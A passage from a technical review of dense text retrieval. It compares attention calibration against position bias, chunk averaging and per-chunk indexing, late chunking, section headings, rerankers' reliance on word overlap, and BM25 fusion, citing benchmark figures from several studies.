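| gte-multilingual-base | Calibrated | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 49.6 |
| gte-multilingual-base | Averaged chunks | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 42.9 |
| bge-m3 | Unchanged | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 56.0 |
| bge-m3 | Calibrated | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 56.6 |
| bge-m3 | Averaged chunks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 45.5 |

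PSI fell in every length band, and also when English documents were searched with queries in eight other languages. Michail and colleagues report reductions of up to 43% in PSI and gains of up to 4.8% in nDCG@10, but these come from different models. The 43% reduction is for bge-m3 with queries in other languages, where PSI fell from 0.37 to 0.21 for the longest documents. The 4.8% gain is for gte-multilingual-base in the setting shown here, where its PSI fell by 19% to 29%.

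Calibration reduces position bias but doesn't remove it. For the longest documents, gte-multilingual-base still scores half as well at its worst position as at its best. Results for bge-m3 became more even across positions, but its nDCG@10 fell by 0.3 and 0.6 points in the two longest bands, which cover documents over 1,024 tokens. Without calibration, bge-m3 scored 47.6 on the longest documents in this study but 29.7 in Zeng and colleagues' original PosIR results, so the two groups must have run it differently. Comparing the calibrated and uncalibrated versions is still fair because both results come from the same study. The reductions in bias can't be compared directly with those from balanced training, because Yu and colleagues measured those against deliberately skewed retrievers.

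General search performance barely changed, with average nDCG@10 on NanoBEIR falling from 62.4 to 62.2 for gte-multilingual-base and from 60.6 to 60.3 for bge-m3. However, this is a weak test of side effects because most NanoBEIR documents fill only one or two baskets, which leaves little to redistribute.

Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which uses the last token's vector, had the most room to improve on FineWeb-PosQ. With the original formula at half strength, its score rose from 65.6 to 75.6 for late answers and fell from 88.5 to 83.5 for early ones, while PSI fell from 0.259 to 0.094. Keeping $a_s$ gave no consistent advantage. Calibrating only the last of its 28 layers had almost no effect, whereas last-layer calibration had a modest effect in the two first-token models. Michail and colleagues did not run this model on PosIR or NanoBEIR, so its only results come from the dataset they used to choose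 the settings.

Calibration adds no time to a search, but the developer has to re-encode the whole collection. The new implementation adds 4% to encoding time for gte-multilingual-base and 10% for bge-m3. These increases are relative to a slow way of computing attention, which calibration requires because it changes individual attention weights. The faster standard routine takes about half as long for the first model and a third as long for the second, so indexing could take two to three times as long as before.

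All these experiments concern position bias. Calibration might do little on ColDeR's foils even when the answer is in the middle, because a nine-sentence document probably fills only a few baskets.

### Averaging chunk vectors

Averaging separately encoded chunks removes nearly all information about their order, because their order doesn't affect the average. It lowered PSI in 14 of 16 combinations of model, length band and language setting, but it also lowered nDCG@10 by 4.5 to 10.4 points.

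One likely reason is dilution, since in a document with nine chunks, the chunk with the evidence contributes only a ninth of the average. But length alone doesn't explain the pattern. For gte-multilingual-base, averaging lowered nDCG@10 from 61.3 to 43.9 on the shortest documents and raised it from 32.0 to 39.5 on the longest. Averaging may hurt short documents because their chunks are small and lack context, and help the longest ones because this model did so badly when it encoded them whole.

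The averaged vectors contain almost no information about chunk order, yet their PSI is between 0.18 and 0.35. Differences between the questions, chance, and the answer's place within its chunk must account for most of that, so a PSI in this range doesn't necessarily indicate strong position bias.

### Indexing chunks separately

A system can instead keep every chunk's vector and give the document the score of its best chunk. For chunk embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_m$,

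$$s(q, D) = \max_{i}\; q^\top c_i .$$

This addresses dilution directly. In the earlier example, averaging an evidence sentence with eight sentences of unrelated filler lowered the cosine from 0.80 to 0.27. If each sentence had its own vector, the document would keep the 0.80. Moving a whole chunk elsewhere in the document would also leave its score unchanged.

The biases can still occur within and between chunks. An answer at the end of a 512-token chunk may score lower than one at the start, and a short leftover chunk may outrank a full one. Ranking documents by their highest-scoring chunk also gives long documents more chances to outrank the evidence. If each unrelated chunk independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of outscoring the evidence, a document with one such chunk outscores it 0.1% of the time, and a document with 20 does so about 2% of the time.

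*Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (Bhat, Rudat and colleagues, 2025) found that 64-token chunks worked best on SQuAD, where answers are short and specific, ranking the right chunk first for 64.1% of questions. Chunks of 512 tokens lowered this by 10% to 15%, even though larger chunks leave fewer wrong ones to choose from. Larger chunks did better on datasets with long or scattered answers. These results fit the dilution account, but unlike ColDeR, the study did not hold the evidence constant while varying the text around it.

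Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, compared ways of splitting documents on six BEIR datasets, scoring each document by its best chunk. With the model jina-v3, average nDCG@10 was 0.495 for paragraphs, 0.485 for blocks of 256 tokens and 0.389 for single facts that a language model had extracted. The single facts seem to do worse because they lose too much context. Dilution can't be the cause, since they contain almost no filler.

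### What a chunk loses

"He became emperor in 1804" is of little use for a question about Napoleon if his name is in the previous chunk. The example comes from Conti, Faysse and colleagues (2025), in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage*, who built a benchmark of such cases. They also tested three ways to restore the context:

- A language model writes a short introduction for each chunk, and the encoder processes the two together.
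- Late chunking encodes the whole document first, then averages the token vectors within each chunk, so each vector can draw on text outside its chunk.
- Late chunking with extra training uses other chunks of the same document as negatives, which encourages each vector to stay distinct from its neighbours.

The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100. The dense rows all use the same ModernBERT retriever.

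| Method | Football | Insurance | Covid-QA | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 53.7 | 41.5 |
| Separate chunks | 19.1 | 12.4 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| Separate chunks with written introductions | 53.9 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 72.4 |
| Late chunking | 54.6 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 61.0 |
| Late chunking with extra training | 63.9 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 75.6 |

Some of these gains are large because of how the test data was designed. For the football articles, a language model removed the subject's name from every chunk except the first, and the insurance questions all concern one document of 60 chunks. On Covid-QA, where technical terms in the chunk already match the question, late chunking lowered the score by 21.7 points. The extra training recovered most of that loss but reduced the retriever's score on NanoBEIR from 63.2 to 60.4.

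Late chunking can also make chunks of the same document too similar. When Zhou and colleagues searched within individual books, late chunking lowered jina-v3's score for paragraphs from 0.457 to 0.284. It might also bring back some position bias, because Schuhmacher and colleagues found that jina-v3's late-chunking vectors changed more for later articles.

On the BEIR datasets, late chunking helped the single facts most, raising jina-v3's average from 0.389 to 0.479. It made practically no difference for paragraphs, probably because most of these documents have only one paragraph, so both methods produce the same vector. If so, the good result for paragraphs is a result for unsplit documents and provides little evidence about how to split long ones.

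*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) tested late chunking on larger collections. On a million web documents, a 0.6B Qwen model ranked 56.7% of the relevant documents in its top 100 with plain 512-token chunks and 48.0% with late chunking. Part of this loss may come from averaging the token vectors of a model trained to use only the last one. But EmbeddingGemma, which does use an average, also fell, from 57.1% to 50.5%. On a million Wikipedia pages, EmbeddingGemma fell only from 94.7% to 94.0%.

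Using a language model to write an introduction for each document is slow and expensive. Conti and colleagues measured 1,891 milliseconds per document with introductions, compared with 16 for late chunking. Caspari and colleagues estimate that introductions for just 10,000 Wikipedia pages would cost $9.60 to $14.73, and in their tests the introductions rarely improved results. Merola and Singh (2025), in *Reconstructing Context*, found similar scores for the two approaches on part of a medical collection (0.308 with introductions and 0.294 with late chunking), although the version with introductions also combined several rankings.

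### Boundaries and headings

Comparisons of chunking methods often vary both chunk size and where the text is split. Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, tested 36 methods and found that fixed-length character chunks did poorly, with an nDCG@5 below 0.244, while content-aware methods did significantly better. That result alone can't show how much the choice of boundaries matters.

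Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, compared splitting documents at section boundaries with splitting them at a fixed length, keeping the average chunk size the same for each document. Splitting at section boundaries raised a version of nDCG@10 that rewards each new piece of evidence once, by 0.041 on Wikipedia articles and 0.019 on scientific papers. Putting the title and section headings in front of each chunk added another 0.011 and 0.009. Fixed-length chunks with introductions written by a language model did worse than section-based chunks with no added text.

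Any added text changes an embedding, so headings from other documents were also tested. These gave no benefit on Wikipedia and slightly hurt results on the papers, which shows that the content of the real headings matters.

Headings could strengthen some of the other biases, though. If every chunk of an article begins with "*Assassin's Creed Unity*", the chunk about reviews matches the name in the query just as well as the chunk that names the publisher does. The heading helps the system find the right article, but not the right chunk within it. None of these chunking studies measured the effect on literal, repetition or brevity bias with paired documents.

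### What a reranker can repair

A reranker can correct the order of the candidates but cannot add to them. Suppose a retriever places the relevant document among the top 50 for 95% of questions with early answers and 80% of those with late answers. Even a perfect reranker, which has no position bias of its own, would then have an nDCG@10 of 0.95 for the first group and 0.80 for the second, which gives a PSI of 0.16.

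Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that, on the scientific papers, the top 50 chunks from their best method contained only about 30% of the evidence passages. Reranking those chunks raised the score from 0.125 to 0.165 but could not recover the passages missing from them.

They also tested adding a first stage that picks five sections, so that the search covers only the chunks in them. This lowered the score by 0.033 on Wikipedia and 0.015 on the papers. Each section's vector was the average of its chunk vectors, so dilution may have contributed. On the papers, the first stage had to choose among about 22,000 sections, and only 17% to 20% of questions had their evidence in one of the five it picked.

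When the evidence reaches the reranker, its position matters much less. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), the preprint of Zeng and colleagues' first position study, one bge reranker scored 95.2 on FineWeb-PosQ when the answer was at the beginning and 94.7 when it was at the end. The scores for bge-m3 were 88.6 and 80.4.

Rerankers have their own difficulty with wording. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, gave six rerankers real questions and claims, each with a set of passages. For each set they computed

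$$D = \max_{p \in \text{relevant}} \text{BM25}(q,p) \;-\; \max_{p \in \text{other}} \text{BM25}(q,p) .$$

If the highest BM25 score is 6 among the relevant passages and 9 among the others, then $D = -3$, meaning that an irrelevant passage shares more of the query's words. The rerankers made more mistakes when $D$ was low.

The problem was clearest on DRUID, a set of claims with evidence from the web. A bge reranker put a relevant passage first for 73% of the claims, compared with 66% for BM25. When Hagström and colleagues treated BM25's scores as the correct answers instead of the human labels, the same reranker was right 88% of the time, so it agreed with BM25 more often than with the labels. GPT-4o also agreed more often with BM25 until they adapted its prompt to fact-checking. Its accuracy then rose from 73% to 83%, and it agreed more often with the human labels.

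This is weaker evidence of literal bias in rerankers than a name-swapping test would give, because passages that share few words with a claim may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as missing context. Adding page titles raised the bge reranker's accuracy on Natural Questions from 68% to 76%, which suggests that missing context was part of the difficulty there.

How rerankers handle brevity and repetition is less clear. GPT-4o-mini could usually find the answer in ColDeR's evidence documents, but this doesn't show that a reranker would rank such a document above a foil.

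### Combining dense scores with BM25

BM25 can add candidates that the dense retriever misses. Many hybrid systems combine the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document the score

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{dense}}(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{BM25}}(d)} ,$$

where $r$ is the document's rank in each list. A document that ranks 150th for the dense retriever and 3rd for BM25 gets 0.0206. This is less than the 0.0250 for a document that ranks 20th in both, but it may well be enough to reach the reranker.

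This is promising for answers that come late in a passage, because BM25 ignores position. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, BM25 scored 89.6 on FineWeb-PosQ for answers at the beginning and 88.8 for those at the end, where it beat bge-m3 by more than eight points. A language model wrote those questions from the passages and may have reused their words, which would inflate BM25's scores. Rare names are another promising case, since dense retrievers tend to give them too little weight.

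BM25 is unlikely to help against ColDeR's foils, because it also rewards exact words, repetition and short documents. With the usual constants, it multiplies a word's weight by 1.76 if the word occurs three times in a document of half the average length, but by 0.71 if it occurs once in a document of twice the average length. The foil about *Assassin's Creed Unity* would therefore gain much more from the words of the title than the document that names Ubisoft would. If BM25 and the dense retriever both rank the foil above that document, reciprocal rank fusion will too.

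BM25 doesn't help either when the right chunk lacks the query's words. On Conti and colleagues' insurance questions, it scored 0.0 and the trained late-chunking model scored 100, so combining the two equally could only have matched the late-chunking model's score or lowered it.

Even on ordinary collections, one list can be much weaker than the other. *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a study of when hybrid search hurts, measured an nDCG@10 of 0.656 for BM25 and 0.892 for Qwen3-Embedding on TREC-COVID. BM25 scored only 0.459 with a different implementation, the Python package rank_bm25. A developer who tests a hybrid with that package could easily blame the combination of the two lists for a fault in the package.
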